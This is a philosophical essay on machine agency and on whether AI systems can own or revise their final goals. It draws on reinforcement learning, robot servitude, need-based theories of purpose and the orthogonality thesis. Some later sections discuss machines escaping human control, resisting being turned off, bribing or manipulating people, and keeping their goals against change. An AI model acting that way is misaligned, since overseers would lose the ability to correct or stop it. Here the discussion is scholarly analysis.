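Suppose the guardian is on a plain. It can recharge there in weak sunlight, which brings a reward of 2. Or it can cross a ridge, which brings no reward but leads to a valley where recharging brings 10. All its estimates start at 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, each correction is half the error, and a trip ends when the robot has recharged.

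| Trip | New estimate for crossing the ridge | New estimate for recharging in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + ½(0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0 | 0 + ½(10 − 0) = 5 |
| 2 | 0 + ½(0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25 | 5 + ½(10 − 5) = 7.5 |
| 3 | 2.25 + ½(0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25) = 4.5 | 7.5 + ½(10 − 7.5) = 8.75 |

The robot learns nothing about the ridge from its first crossing, because it doesn't yet know what is in the valley. On the second trip, it adds some of the valley's value to its estimate for crossing, bringing the estimate to 2.25. This already exceeds 2, the most that staying on the plain can be worth. After many trips the estimate approaches 9. The robot then crosses the ridge because of what lies on the other side, and nobody had to tell it about the valley. A program that reached human level on Atari games in 2015 learned in much the same way, with the game score as its reward.

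Butlin concludes that reinforcement learners are agents in a minimal sense and that image classifiers like AlexNet are not. He goes further in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), arguing that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead before they act are capable of something one may reasonably call acting for reasons. A guardian that compared routes in a stored map before setting off would be an example.

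However, the guardian has learned only *how* to get what the owner chose to reward. It acquired the goal of crossing the ridge through its own dealings with the world, but that is a sub-goal, as Popa would expect. Its final goal is still the one it started with. But the bird didn't choose to like the taste of pellets either, so if the fixed reward disqualifies the guardian, the bird should be disqualified too.

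### Strawson's regress

Perhaps the guardian should have to choose its own reward. Suppose that in 2300 it decides to count the villagers' safety as well as the sleeper's. It must have had some standard by which this looked like an improvement. Either the owner supplied that standard, and the choice rests on something the robot didn't choose, or the robot chose it and needed an earlier standard to choose it by.

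Galen Strawson made this argument about people in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994). When someone acts for a reason, what they do depends on what they are like, especially on what they value. To be ultimately responsible for the act, they would have to be responsible for being like that, so they would have to have chosen to be that way. They could have made that choice only by principles they already held, which they would also have to have chosen, and so on without end. Nobody can have completed an infinite series of choices, so Strawson concluded that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. The argument applies whether or not the world is deterministic, because people don't choose the values they acquire by chance either.

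Even someone who doubts that moral responsibility requires anything so extreme can learn from the regress that no one chose the basis of all their choices. If owning a goal required having made it and everything it was based on, neither the driver nor the guardian would own any of their goals. Anyone who wants to exclude only the machine therefore needs a weaker requirement.

One weaker demand comes from the philosopher Margaret Boden, whose account Michael Wheeler discusses in a handbook chapter on autonomy. She thinks an agent is more autonomous the more its own experience has shaped the mechanisms that control its behaviour, the more those mechanisms arose from within it instead of from an outside design, and the more it can reflect on them and change them. The guardian would score well on experience after a few decades, but rather badly on the origin of its mechanisms. Its score for reflection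 would depend on whether it can do more than monitor itself.

Wheeler thinks Boden's account still doesn't explain what makes a plan of life the agent's own. But treating ownership as a matter of degree does fit the boatbuilder's son better than a yes-or-no answer. At eight he loved boats because his father had arranged it. If he grew sick of them at twenty, worked in an office, and came back to the yard at thirty, the love had become more his own by then.

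### Built to want to serve

If a machine could own a goal that people had designed into it, people could build machines that sincerely want to do people's chores. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) defends building such robots even if they are persons. He starts with retrievers, which people bred to fetch. They plainly enjoy fetching, so it isn't wrong to let them do it, and making a retriever far more intelligent wouldn't obviously make it wrong. He then imagines a robot that finds freshly washed clothes as rewarding as humans find an orgasm. He thinks this desire, though it seems arbitrary, is no odder than wanting dried leaves in hot water. He argues that the robot isn't a slave, because slavery means forcing someone to work against their will and the robot is doing what it most wants to do.

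Petersen offers Kantians a dilemma. If the robot is capable of autonomy, letting it do laundry respects one of its own ends. If it isn't, people can't wrong it by giving it laundry, just as they can't wrong a washing machine. He grants that a life of laundry may be poorer than a life of friendship and philosophy, and that turning a philosopher into a launderer would be wrong. But the designers are choosing whether a contented launderer should exist at all, and he doesn't see how adding one makes the world worse. He admits that this claim leads to notorious difficulties in population ethics.

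Bales argues that creating a willing servant would violate its autonomy. His argument applies only to AI systems with moral status, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake, and he assumes that some future systems will have it. He makes the servants' situation as good as he can. They are about as intelligent as people, love their work, and never have to do anything immoral. They could leave whenever they liked, but they never do, because their only desires concern their service.

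Bales doubts that he would be any less autonomous if he found out that a god had designed him, so he doesn't object to the servant merely because somebody gave it its desires. His first objection is that those desires are derivative. The servant wants to vacuum because someone else wants a clean room, and to cook because someone else wants dinner. He compares it to the wife in a 1973 example by Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. She seems to lack self-respect, even though she, unlike the servant, has a few wishes of her own. His second objection is to how the servant was created. Its makers directed its agency toward their own wants, as one shapes a tool, and he thinks that shows disrespect for the agent they were making.

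The charge of derivative desires fits a robot that wants whatever its owner wants much better than it fits Petersen's laundry robot, which likes clean laundry for its own sake and would presumably wash sheets in an empty house. Bales answers the point about retrievers similarly, arguing that they have many desires unrelated to people and often want to keep fetching long after the person wants to stop throwing.

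Bales's objection to creating the laundry robot therefore has to rest mainly on its makers' motives. But the boatyard owner also shaped his son's desires for his own benefit. If the son remained autonomous, it was probably because he had other things to care about and could leave the yard for an office job. This suggests that making a mere servant is wrong less because of the makers' motives than because they leave it so little to care about besides its work.

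Bales also rejects the idea that the makers do nothing wrong if the servant is glad to exist. It can be wrong for a husband to change his wife's restaurant order to a healthier dish while she is out of the room, even if this leaves her no worse off. He mentions Gregory Kavka's harder case of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery. Most people would condemn them even if the child's life turned out to be worth living.

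Petersen thinks that being a person plausibly involves being able to reflect on one's desires and reject them. He concedes that if the laundry robot ever renounced laundry, forcing it to carry on *would* be slavery. He adds that competent designers would make this very hard for the robot, perhaps as hard as it is for a human being to give up food or sex. This causes trouble for his view, because the better the designers do their job, the less the robot's freedom to leave is worth. If they made it impossible for the robot to reject its desire to do laundry, the robot would fail Petersen's own condition for being a person.

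Neither of them denies that the servant's desires are its own. Bales's complaint depends on this, because if the wish for clean laundry were really the customer's, there would be no agent whose autonomy the design could violate. His willing servant is therefore a full agent, though he would deny that it governs itself.

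## Needs and interests as a source of goals

Petersen imagined a laundry robot that wants clean clothes, whereas the courier robot only stores a number for punctuality. One way to tell wanting from storing a number is to ask what each robot stands to lose. If the clothes stay dirty or the parcel arrives late, a person is worse off, but it isn't obvious that either robot is. Several philosophers and biologists have concluded that only a being with something to lose has goals of its own. They can accept that evolution and her mother shaped the driver's goals, because on their view it matters that she can go hungry, fall ill and die, not where her goals came from.

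### The torpedo and the animal

In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed a definition of purpose that machines could meet. A homing torpedo detects a ship, registers how far off course it is, and steers to reduce the error. They held that behaviour guided by this kind of feedback is purposeful, whether in an animal or a machine. The idea became central to cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

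The philosopher Hans Jonas answered in a 1953 essay, later included in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He distinguished carrying out a purpose from having one. The torpedo carries out the purpose of the people who launched it, and feedback explains how it reaches the ship, but not why reaching the ship should matter to the torpedo. Jonas thought the definition left out need. An animal perceives and moves, as a torpedo does in a limited sense, but it also feels hunger and fear, and without them it would have no reason to act on what it perceives. He traced these feelings to metabolism. A machine exists whether it is running or switched off, but an animal exists only as long as its body keeps replacing its materials.

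Jonas overstated the contrast between organisms and machines. Some seeds have sprouted after centuries, and tardigrades, microscopic animals that live in moss, can dry out, nearly stop their metabolism, and revive years later. Machines also deteriorate, for example by rusting. The remaining difference is that a revived tardigrade repairs itself, while a rusty torpedo needs a mechanic.

Jonas's account also leaves it unclear how anyone could find out whether a new kind of machine has purposes. According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), he grounded the reality of purpose in phenomenology, the study of first-person experience, rather than in scientific explanation. People know from their own experience what it is to need something, but they can't use that method to check whether a robot needs anything.

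The philosopher John Haugeland made a related complaint in 1979, that computers "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes, explains that he thought computers have no sense of self, and so no sense that an experience can diminish or enlarge it. He inferred that they couldn't fully understand language, because someone who translates an embarrassing story into German has to grasp why it is embarrassing. Programs now translate such stories fluently, so a good translation is poor evidence that the translator cares about anything. But Haugeland's point about caring still holds. Someone who tells a humiliating story at dinner risks her standing with her friends, while the program that translates it doesn't seem to risk anything. Her risk also differs from the one Jonas had in mind, since she can lose face without being in danger of dying.

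### What a bacterium can get wrong

Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, joined Jonas's philosophy to a biological theory of how organisms produce themselves. Kant held that people can't help thinking of organisms as having purposes, but that science can't show that organisms really have them. Weber and Varela claimed that biology could now move beyond this position.

In a living cell, for example, chemical reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds the reacting chemicals together. Without it, the chemicals would drift apart and the reactions would stop. Each process depends on others in the network and would not last long alone. A system organised like this has constitutive autonomy, which Barandiaran and colleagues use to explain how their three conditions for agency can arise in nature.

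One condition is that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Similarly, a robot's battery counts as part of the robot and its charging station doesn't, largely because people find it useful to draw the line there. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell stops this regress because the difference between the processes that sustain one another and those that merely affect them doesn't depend on an observer.

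The system must also be an active source of what happens. Supplying the energy is a poor test of this, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor is it enough to compare movements, because a person who dives off a cliff and one who falls off it move in nearly the same way after the first split second. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead at who changes the conditions of the interaction:

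$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S)$$

Here $S$ is the state of the system, $E$ is the state of its environment, and $Q$ is the whole set of conditions on how they affect each other. The first two equations treat the system and its environment alike, but the third does not, because the system's state changes $p$, a part of $Q$, during some period $T$. When the diver jumps, for example, her muscles change her contact with the rock, and gravity then pulls her down.

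Finally, the system must act by a norm that comes from its own organisation. A bacterium can fail to meet such a norm, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the laws of nature. By producing itself, the bacterium creates conditions that it must meet to go on existing. If it doesn't find sugar, the reactions that make it up will stop and it will die. An organism can therefore fail by its own standard, without an observer supplying one.

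Barandiaran and colleagues supply the first four rows of the following table, and the last applies their conditions to the courier robot.

| Case | Marks itself off? | Active source? | Norm of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if osmosis benefits it |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes |
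| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Courier robot choosing a road | No | Yes | No |

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, object that persistence is too permissive a test of agency, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. Barandiaran and colleagues can exclude a candle flame. Its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but it does nothing to find more wax when the candle burns low, whereas a bacterium changes how it swims when sugar becomes scarce. López-Díaz and Gershenson also require the system to adjust what it does in the light of possible futures. They warn against treating agency as something that simply comes with life, because that would leave it unexplained.

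A bigger difficulty is the step from needing something to having it as a goal. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) holds that goals take the place of equilibria in systems like these. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl reaches equilibrium and stays there, but a bacterium in equilibrium with its surroundings is dead. This shows that the bacterium must be active to survive, but not that surviving is good *for* the bacterium, which is what Jonas meant by having a purpose.

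### Mortal bodies and immortal programs

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, conclude from a similar account that organisms are agents and algorithms are not. They argue that an organism has to pick out, from countless things that might bear on what it should do next, the few that do. Which things those are depends on the organism. To a tiny paramecium, water is like syrup that it has to drill through, but a porpoise hardly notices how thick it is. An algorithm, they argue, never faces this problem, because its program already fixes what can count as relevant.

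Picking out what is relevant requires goals, because nothing is relevant to a being for which nothing is good or bad. Jaeger and colleagues argue that the motivation to pursue goals comes from fragility and mortality. They allow that engineers can build something that mimics motivation, but insist that real motivation can only come from a precarious existence, and that machines have only the purposes people gave them.

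This argument is weakest where it moves from relevance to having goals of one's own. A detective can work out which facts matter to a client's lawsuit without caring who wins. Similarly, the courier robot can register that roadworks matter to punctuality even though the company chose punctuality as the goal. *Agency in Humans and AI* adds that AlphaZero played better as its developers removed human input, so it must have learned for itself which features of a position were important. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that chess has fixed rules and the world doesn't, but that reply is about how flexible a program is and no longer involves mortality.

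Their claim about mortality also fits programs better than robots. An algorithm can't die, but a robot that runs one is a physical object and can be in danger. If robots have no stake in what they do, it's because engineers have given them bodies they don't have to maintain.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also contrast machines with a bacterium that pursues survival. They deny that current AI systems have even basic agency, because these systems work within objectives that people programmed. But the bacterium didn't choose its objective either, so the contrast must rest on something else, and the obvious candidate is that the bacterium dies if it fails. They don't think basic agency requires consciousness, and they leave open that a future machine could have basic agency.

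### Microbes with a research budget

Popa would deny that even an artificial organism has its own goals. She imagines scientists giving synthetic life forms the ability to reproduce because this would use fewer resources than making every generation from scratch. The research project would then explain why the offspring existed and behaved as they did. An animal, by contrast, has survival and reproduction as goals of its own, even if it can't represent them.

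Suppose a laboratory designs a microbe that eats spilled oil. The laboratory's plans explain why the microbe exists and why it eats oil instead of sugar, but the need for oil belongs to the microbe, which will starve without it whether or not the laboratory wants it to. A lamb's hunger is likewise its own, even though the lamb exists because a farmer wanted wool. If the project lost its funding and some microbes escaped to a natural oil seep, their descendants would keep looking for oil there, and after a thousand generations the laboratory's plans would explain very little of what they did.

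Popa sets constitutive autonomy aside because behavioural autonomy is more relevant to her purposes. That is reasonable for the mental-health monitor, which doesn't produce or maintain itself, but it leaves out the property that would most plausibly give artificial organisms something at stake.

### A robot that can get hurt

In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed a way to give robots a stake in what happens to them. They noted that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals those are. In their view, an intelligent agent should have the goal of preserving itself. Living things preserve themselves through homeostasis, which keeps temperature, blood sugar and other bodily conditions within the limits they need to survive.

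Man and Damasio suggested building robots from soft materials full of sensors, which would register pressure and damage throughout the body. They wanted the robot to be vulnerable, and a soft one would be easier to hurt than a metal one. A neural network would connect what the robot sensed outside its body with what was happening inside, so that it could learn which things were bad for its body. Its internal condition would then help it evaluate its behaviour, as feelings do in animals. They wrote of "equivalents" to feeling and didn't claim that the robot would certainly experience anything.

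Their robot differs from one that merely keeps its battery charged. If engineers program the courier robot to recharge whenever its battery falls to 15 per cent, recharging is only a sub-goal. If the battery goes flat anyway, the robot stops at the roadside and carries on as before once somebody plugs it in. The flat battery only delays its work, and the delay matters more to the company than to the robot.

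Now suppose the engineers give the robot a soft skin that tears easily and heals only while the power is on. If the robot goes without power for too long, water gets in and destroys everything it has learned. This robot needs electricity in a way that the first one didn't. The need is real even though the engineers designed it. Breeders likewise gave many sheep fleeces that never stop growing, and those sheep suffer if nobody shears them.

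The robot's response to changes would show whether it acts on its own need or on the company's interests. Suppose hail is falling on the motorway. With punctuality at 20, the motorway normally scores 15 and the back road 14. The robot takes 2 points off the motorway for likely damage to its skin, which leaves 13, so it uses the back road. If the 2 stands for the company's repair bill, it is another of the company's numbers. It drops to 0 once an insurer agrees to pay for repairs, and the robot takes the motorway despite the hail. If the 2 instead reflects how far the damage would threaten the robot's survival, the insurance doesn't change it, and the robot stays on the back road.

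Experience could also correct this second number, unlike the company's 20. A robot that kept breaking down after hailstorms would have evidence that 2 was too low. Hume would object that the robot could learn from this evidence only how to last longer, not that it should want to last. The engineers would also have to decide how much weight to give survival against delivering parcels, and their customers would probably want it to have very little. Even so, the robot, like the driver, would have a consideration besides the company's goal that could count against a delivery.

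*Agency in Humans and AI* leaves needs out of its account of agency, which it treats as a profile of capacities, such as representing one's surroundings, pursuing goals and learning from mistakes. On this account, a sponge larva and a smart vacuum cleaner are both modest agents. The larva swims towards light, dodges threats and looks for a place to anchor on a reef. The vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room, checks the dust level and switches itself on. If these capacities explain what both do, a system can pursue a goal without needing anything. But the larva will die if it never settles, while a dirty floor is bad only for the people who live there. So needs may have less to do with whether something is an agent than with whose goal it is pursuing.

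### Going bankrupt and giving one's life

A company also has to maintain itself, although it isn't alive. The courier company's drivers deliver parcels, the customers' fees pay the drivers' wages, and without wages the drivers would leave. The company replaces its staff and vans somewhat as a cell replaces its molecules, and it can fail by going bankrupt. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, points out that the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues don't include being alive. She argues that an account like theirs, unlike one based on intentions, can show that systems with people as parts are autonomous agents. Barandiaran and colleagues also hold that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency, since the processes that sustain one another could be social habits instead of chemical reactions.

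This makes the company a problem for the view that self-maintenance gives a being its own goals. When the company goes bankrupt, its drivers and owners suffer, but it's hard to see what harm comes to the company beyond theirs. If a system can have its own goals without being harmed in its own right, it doesn't need to feel anything, and Man and Damasio's robot might qualify even if its "feelings" were only signals. Otherwise, self-maintenance isn't enough, and the robot would also have to feel something.

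Survival also can't be the standard of success for every goal. If some neighbours set up a charity to build a playground and dissolve the charity once the playground opens, the charity has achieved its goal even though it no longer exists.

People can also put a goal above their own survival. A man who dies pushing a child out of the way of a train may have done just what he wanted to do, but his act would be a failure if his only standard were staying alive. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that mental life can ground agency too, because people's goals go beyond biological values and a person is also a mesh of habits that asserts its own identity through what they do. On this account, the man's act need not be a failure, because it expressed the identity his habits had formed.

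But his death ended his habits along with his metabolism, so his act can't have been a way of maintaining them. The reply works only if an agent can express its identity without preserving it. The reply also makes machines harder to exclude, because a machine might have habits that support one another even if its body needed nothing.

A defender of Jonas could make the weaker claim that a being must have needs before it can care about anything, but can then come to care about things other than itself. This fits human beings, who start life hungry and helpless. But if a doctor made the driver's body invulnerable, so that she never again needed food, warmth or rest, she would still want her daughter to be happy. A defender could reply that she learned to care while she was mortal. But her goals would no longer depend on what could happen to her body, and what she still had at stake would be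 closer to what Haugeland described than to what Jonas did.

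## Can a rational machine change its final goal?

The driver could also change her mind about what matters most to her. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, mentions a person who devotes years to a political cause and then gives it up for her family. If a machine could do something similar, there would be more reason to call its goal its own. But several influential writers on advanced AI think a rational machine would never change its final goal.

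### A machine that values only paper clips

Totschnig finds what he calls the finality argument in the work of the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its premise is that a rational agent has a well-defined final goal, because without one it would do nothing or act arbitrarily. Such an agent would judge every option by that goal, including changing the goal. Since it would do less for its present goal with a different one, it would keep the goal it has.

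Suppose a machine values only paper clips. If it keeps this goal, it expects to make 100 clips. If it came to value stamps instead, it would collect 500 stamps and make only 10 clips, to hold its paperwork together. It makes the choice while it still values clips, so the stamps count for nothing:

$$EU_{\text{clips}}(\text{keep})=100,\qquad EU_{\text{clips}}(\text{switch})=10$$

The machine therefore keeps its goal. If it judged each goal by how well it would do at that goal, it would have a reason to adopt whichever goal was easiest, and it would be hard to say that it valued clips at all.

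Now suppose a stamp collector offers the machine 120 clips on condition that it comes to value stamps. He can inspect its program, so it can't pretend. Switching is now worth 10 + 120 = 130 clips, so the machine switches. If the chance that he pays is only $p$, switching is worth $10+120p$ clips, which is still more than 100 whenever $p$ is above 0.75. It is therefore too strong to say that a machine that judges everything by its present goal would never change that goal.

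Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued more cautiously that agents usually have a reason to preserve their final goals but might intentionally change them in some situations. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others would trust it in deals. It might change its goals because others have preferences about them, as the stamp collector does. It might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might drop a part of its utility function that takes up more memory than it is worth.

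The stamp deal is a problem for Popa's claim that every goal a machine sets itself is a sub-goal. Suppose that after the switch the machine learns that the collector has cheated and no clips are coming. It still wants stamps, just as a person still wants to be well after learning that a trip to the pharmacy is unnecessary. By that test, stamps are now its final goal, although it adopted them to get clips. Bostrom gives a human example of someone who doesn't especially like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. Popa could reply that the machine chose stamps by a standard its designers supplied. That is true, but how the machine came to have the goal doesn't determine whether the goal is final.

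Some philosophers doubt that a machine would be making a mistake even if it dropped its goal for no reason. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take the means to it. Once the machine has stopped valuing clips, switching to stamps frustrates no goal it still has. Korsgaard likewise saw that reasoning about means does not require an agent to keep its end, so she thought the woman with the bad tooth needed a reason to keep hers.

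This works well for a goal that simply fades, but less well for the clip machine, which compares two options while clips are still its goal. If it chose to switch without the collector's offer, it would be choosing 10 clips over 100. So the finality argument gives a good reason to expect that such a machine won't *choose* to change its goal when that would mean fewer clips, but it doesn't show that the goal will last.

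### Intelligence with almost any goal

People seem to change their final goals. According to Totschnig, defenders of the finality argument reply that most people never had a well-defined final goal. Evolution and social influences left them with a jumble of motives, and different motives prevail at different times. Engineers could give a machine a well-defined final goal. The defenders also warn against assuming that an intelligent machine would share human tastes and find it silly to care only about paperclips.

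This warning rests on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, however clever or dim the agent is. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means. Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone would support the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it, because even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them. He also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought the man was irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning.

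In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. He notes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because a machine that wanted to be less intelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long. He also excludes goals so complicated that the agent would spend years just checking what they were. He argues that, with those exceptions, highly intelligent agents *can exist* with almost any final goal. This is trivial for a machine with a programmed utility function, since engineers could replace the function and leave the planning program unchanged.

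Armstrong explicitly doesn't claim that intelligence and goals vary freely over time. His thesis is therefore compatible with a highly intelligent machine whose goal changes from making paperclips to collecting stamps. The thesis also doesn't specify which goals machines are likely to have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people go from accepting that a hostile AI is possible to overestimating how likely it is.

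### What still counts as a paper clip

Totschnig's main objection is that an agent's goal is not separate from its understanding of the world. The machine's idea of a paperclip depends on its other beliefs, so the meaning of its goal may change as it learns.

Petersen, who imagined the laundry robot, had raised this problem in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). He asks whether a staple counts as a paper clip, or a clip so flimsy that it snaps when used. In his most important case, the machine has turned all the paper, and all the people who might clip it, into objects exactly like the clips on a desk. Suppose the machine can make either 100 ordinary clips or, by using up the world's paper and people, 1,000 of these objects. It should make the 1,000 if they all count as clips, but the 100 if a clip needs some chance of holding paper, because then none of the 1,000 would count.

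Petersen allowed that designers might avoid the question by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes. Totschnig thinks that even this wouldn't fix the goal permanently, because technical terms depend on scientific theories. The metre, for example, is defined in terms of light, a vacuum and the second. He compares the machine to someone today who has to pursue a goal phrased in terms of phlogiston, a substance that early chemists thought burning materials gave off. That person would need to decide whether to follow what the people who set the goal meant or what they would have meant if they had known modern chemistry.

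He is right that no description settles every case in advance. But a revolution in physics might not change how the machine classifies nearly every ordinary clip. A more serious difficulty is that the machine's understanding may never affect the part of it that counts clips. A program that checks only alloy and shape would still award 1,000 points for the useless objects, even if the machine could explain very well what stationery is for. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on Totschnig, the computer scientist Dennis (2020) points out that a utility function measures some quantity, whereas a goal in ordinary speech is usually more abstract. She finds it hard to imagine a superintelligent machine with such a rigid idea of a clip, but isn't convinced that this shows such a machine is impossible.

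Totschnig accepts that the goal may stay the same in name, but he thinks that reinterpreting it amounts, for practical purposes, to full autonomy, because nobody can predict what the machine will come to understand by its goal. By full autonomy he means an agent's ability to decide its final goal, an idea he takes from Kant's self-legislation. But unpredictability doesn't show that the machine has this ability, since the weather is often unpredictable too and decides nothing. A machine that works out that clips have to be usable is more like the one in the nursing home, which concluded that being well included playing cards. Both have reasoned about what their end consists in without considering whether to give it up.

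### How a machine could learn a final goal

A machine can easily learn sub-goals. If mining ore leads to more clips, it goes on mining, and if not, it tries something else. Petersen asks what standard could guide the machine in learning a *final* goal, as the number of clips guides it in learning sub-goals. If it has some standard by which clips fall short, that standard seems to have been its final goal all along. If it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. He calls this Hume's dilemma, and in *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) he again treats it as a problem for anyone who hopes that machines could learn human values.

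He answers that the standard could be coherence among the machine's beliefs and goals. A goal that both requires and rules out clips shorter than 20 nanometres needs revising, and the machine can see that without a deeper goal. He thinks coherence is specific enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

From this Petersen argues that a superintelligent machine might automatically be ethical. Its goal would be too complicated for people to write down fully, so it would have to learn the details by making its goals coherent, both with each other and with those of its future selves. Because a program can copy and rewrite itself, it would find no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. It would then see that it was related to its human designers in the same way, so it would ask why they wanted paperclips and make useful ones. Since the designers' goals also grew out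 of other people's, the machine would eventually try to make everyone's goals cohere, which Petersen thinks is very close to ethical reasoning.

The argument is weakest in its step from the machine's descendants back to its designers. The machine has an obvious reason to want its descendants to value clips, because they will then make more of them, but it has no similar reason to share its designers' goals, which might well reduce the number of clips. Many different goals are also compatible with coherence. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent, and admits that his argument might not apply to a machine with a goal simple enough to specify in advance.

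### Whether clips are worth making

Totschnig has another objection, which he considers incontrovertible. A machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are, including that a goal gets its authority from some value it serves and is irrelevant without one. So it would adopt only goals that seemed valid given the values it recognised. He claims that this would lead it to change its original goal, whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the machine's own will.

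But some goals don't seem to need a further value behind them. The driver wants her daughter to be happy, and she might be unable to name anything this serves. If a biologist explained how evolution had produced her love, she would probably go on loving her daughter and feel no inconsistency. The clip machine could likewise learn that nothing supports its goal and keep making clips. Totschnig can show that it would stop only if it also cares whether its goals have a basis. If it does care, the finality argument applies again, this time to the machine's values, because it now judges clips by its values and has nothing by which to judge those values.

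He suspects that his opponents picture future AI as a more powerful version of today's machines. Segerdahl (2022), commenting on the article, wonders whether the alternative is any better, since it replaces an image of today's machines with an image of ourselves.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, also doubt that a machine could understand so much and never question its goal. They examine the argument that AI threatens human survival because superintelligent machines would escape human control and could have any goal at all. They suspect that "intelligence" changes meaning within the argument. To escape control, a machine would need general intelligence like a person's, but more of it. The claim that it could have any goal is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a goal without reflecting on it.

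Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They then imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a machine suppose it could realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but could never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary.

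The distinction isn't entirely arbitrary, because the bribe would help the machine win and the other thought wouldn't. The general in their example also reasons only about how to reach her goal, since she gives up the battle for the sake of the war. The machine might also understand that people think some things matter more than Go, and use this to distract them, as a con artist uses his victims' scruples. A single notion of intelligence could therefore be general in what it covers and still be compatible with any goal.

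Müller and Cannon consider a reply of this kind, that a machine might have moral insight without the motivation to act on it. They answer that the reply's defenders would have to show this is possible, and ask whether a superintelligent machine without motivation would be dangerous. But the Go machine has motivation, because it is trying to win. Their better point is that people reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, so general intelligence is at least compatible with doing so. Neither side has shown what a generally intelligent machine would have to do.

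### Machines that make mistakes or settle for enough

Dennis thinks machines may change their goals for more mundane reasons. One premise of the finality argument is that the machine can predict which actions will change its goal. No machine could predict this perfectly, because a perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world. Suppose the clip machine expects a software update to raise its output from 100 clips to 105. Installing the update is the correct choice by the machine's own estimates, but the update unexpectedly overwrites its goal, and the machine makes 10 clips and many stamps.

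A machine might also change its goal knowingly, because not every machine looks for the highest expected utility. With little time or memory, a machine may do better by choosing an option that is good enough. Dennis adds that in some branches of AI, a goal is a state that the machine either achieves or doesn't, such as having enough clips. If 10 clips are enough, the machine achieves this goal whether it keeps it or switches to stamps, so the goal gives it no reason not to switch.

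However, this depends on how the machine treats uncertainty. Bostrom describes a machine whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips, but which maximises expected utility. After making them, it could keep checking the count for ever, because each check makes it slightly more certain. Such a machine would also prefer to keep its goal, in case it had miscounted. Only a machine that was satisfied with being fairly sure would be free to change its goal, and it would still need something to make it change.

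Dennis also denies that a fully autonomous machine must be able to change its final goal. She imagines a machine whose final goal is to serve humanity. It makes paperclips only as long as people need more of them, then turns to something else. Totschnig would probably say that this machine isn't fully autonomous, because its final goal is fixed. She replies that philosophers haven't settled what autonomy means, and that many lay people would call such a machine fully autonomous.

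Lay opinion is weak evidence, since people may be thinking only of how well the machine manages without help. But some people try all their lives to do right by others, and they are no less autonomous for never wavering. Their goal also leaves them a great deal to work out, unlike the clip machine's. Someone whose goal never changes may still be able to give it up for a good enough reason. If the machine that serves humanity could do that too, its unchanged goal wouldn't count against it.

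### Changing a goal and deciding on one

The machine decided to install the software update that changed its final goal, but it didn't decide to value stamps. Similarly, a man who takes a pill for his blood pressure and loses his interest in music as a side effect hasn't decided that music is worthless. An error can therefore give a machine a new end without any decision about ends, as the memory fault did when it changed the courier robot's 20 to 2,000.

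The machine that accepted the collector's offer did decide to adopt a new end, and it had a reason. But it chose that end only as a means to more clips, without considering whether stamps were worth collecting or clips worth making.

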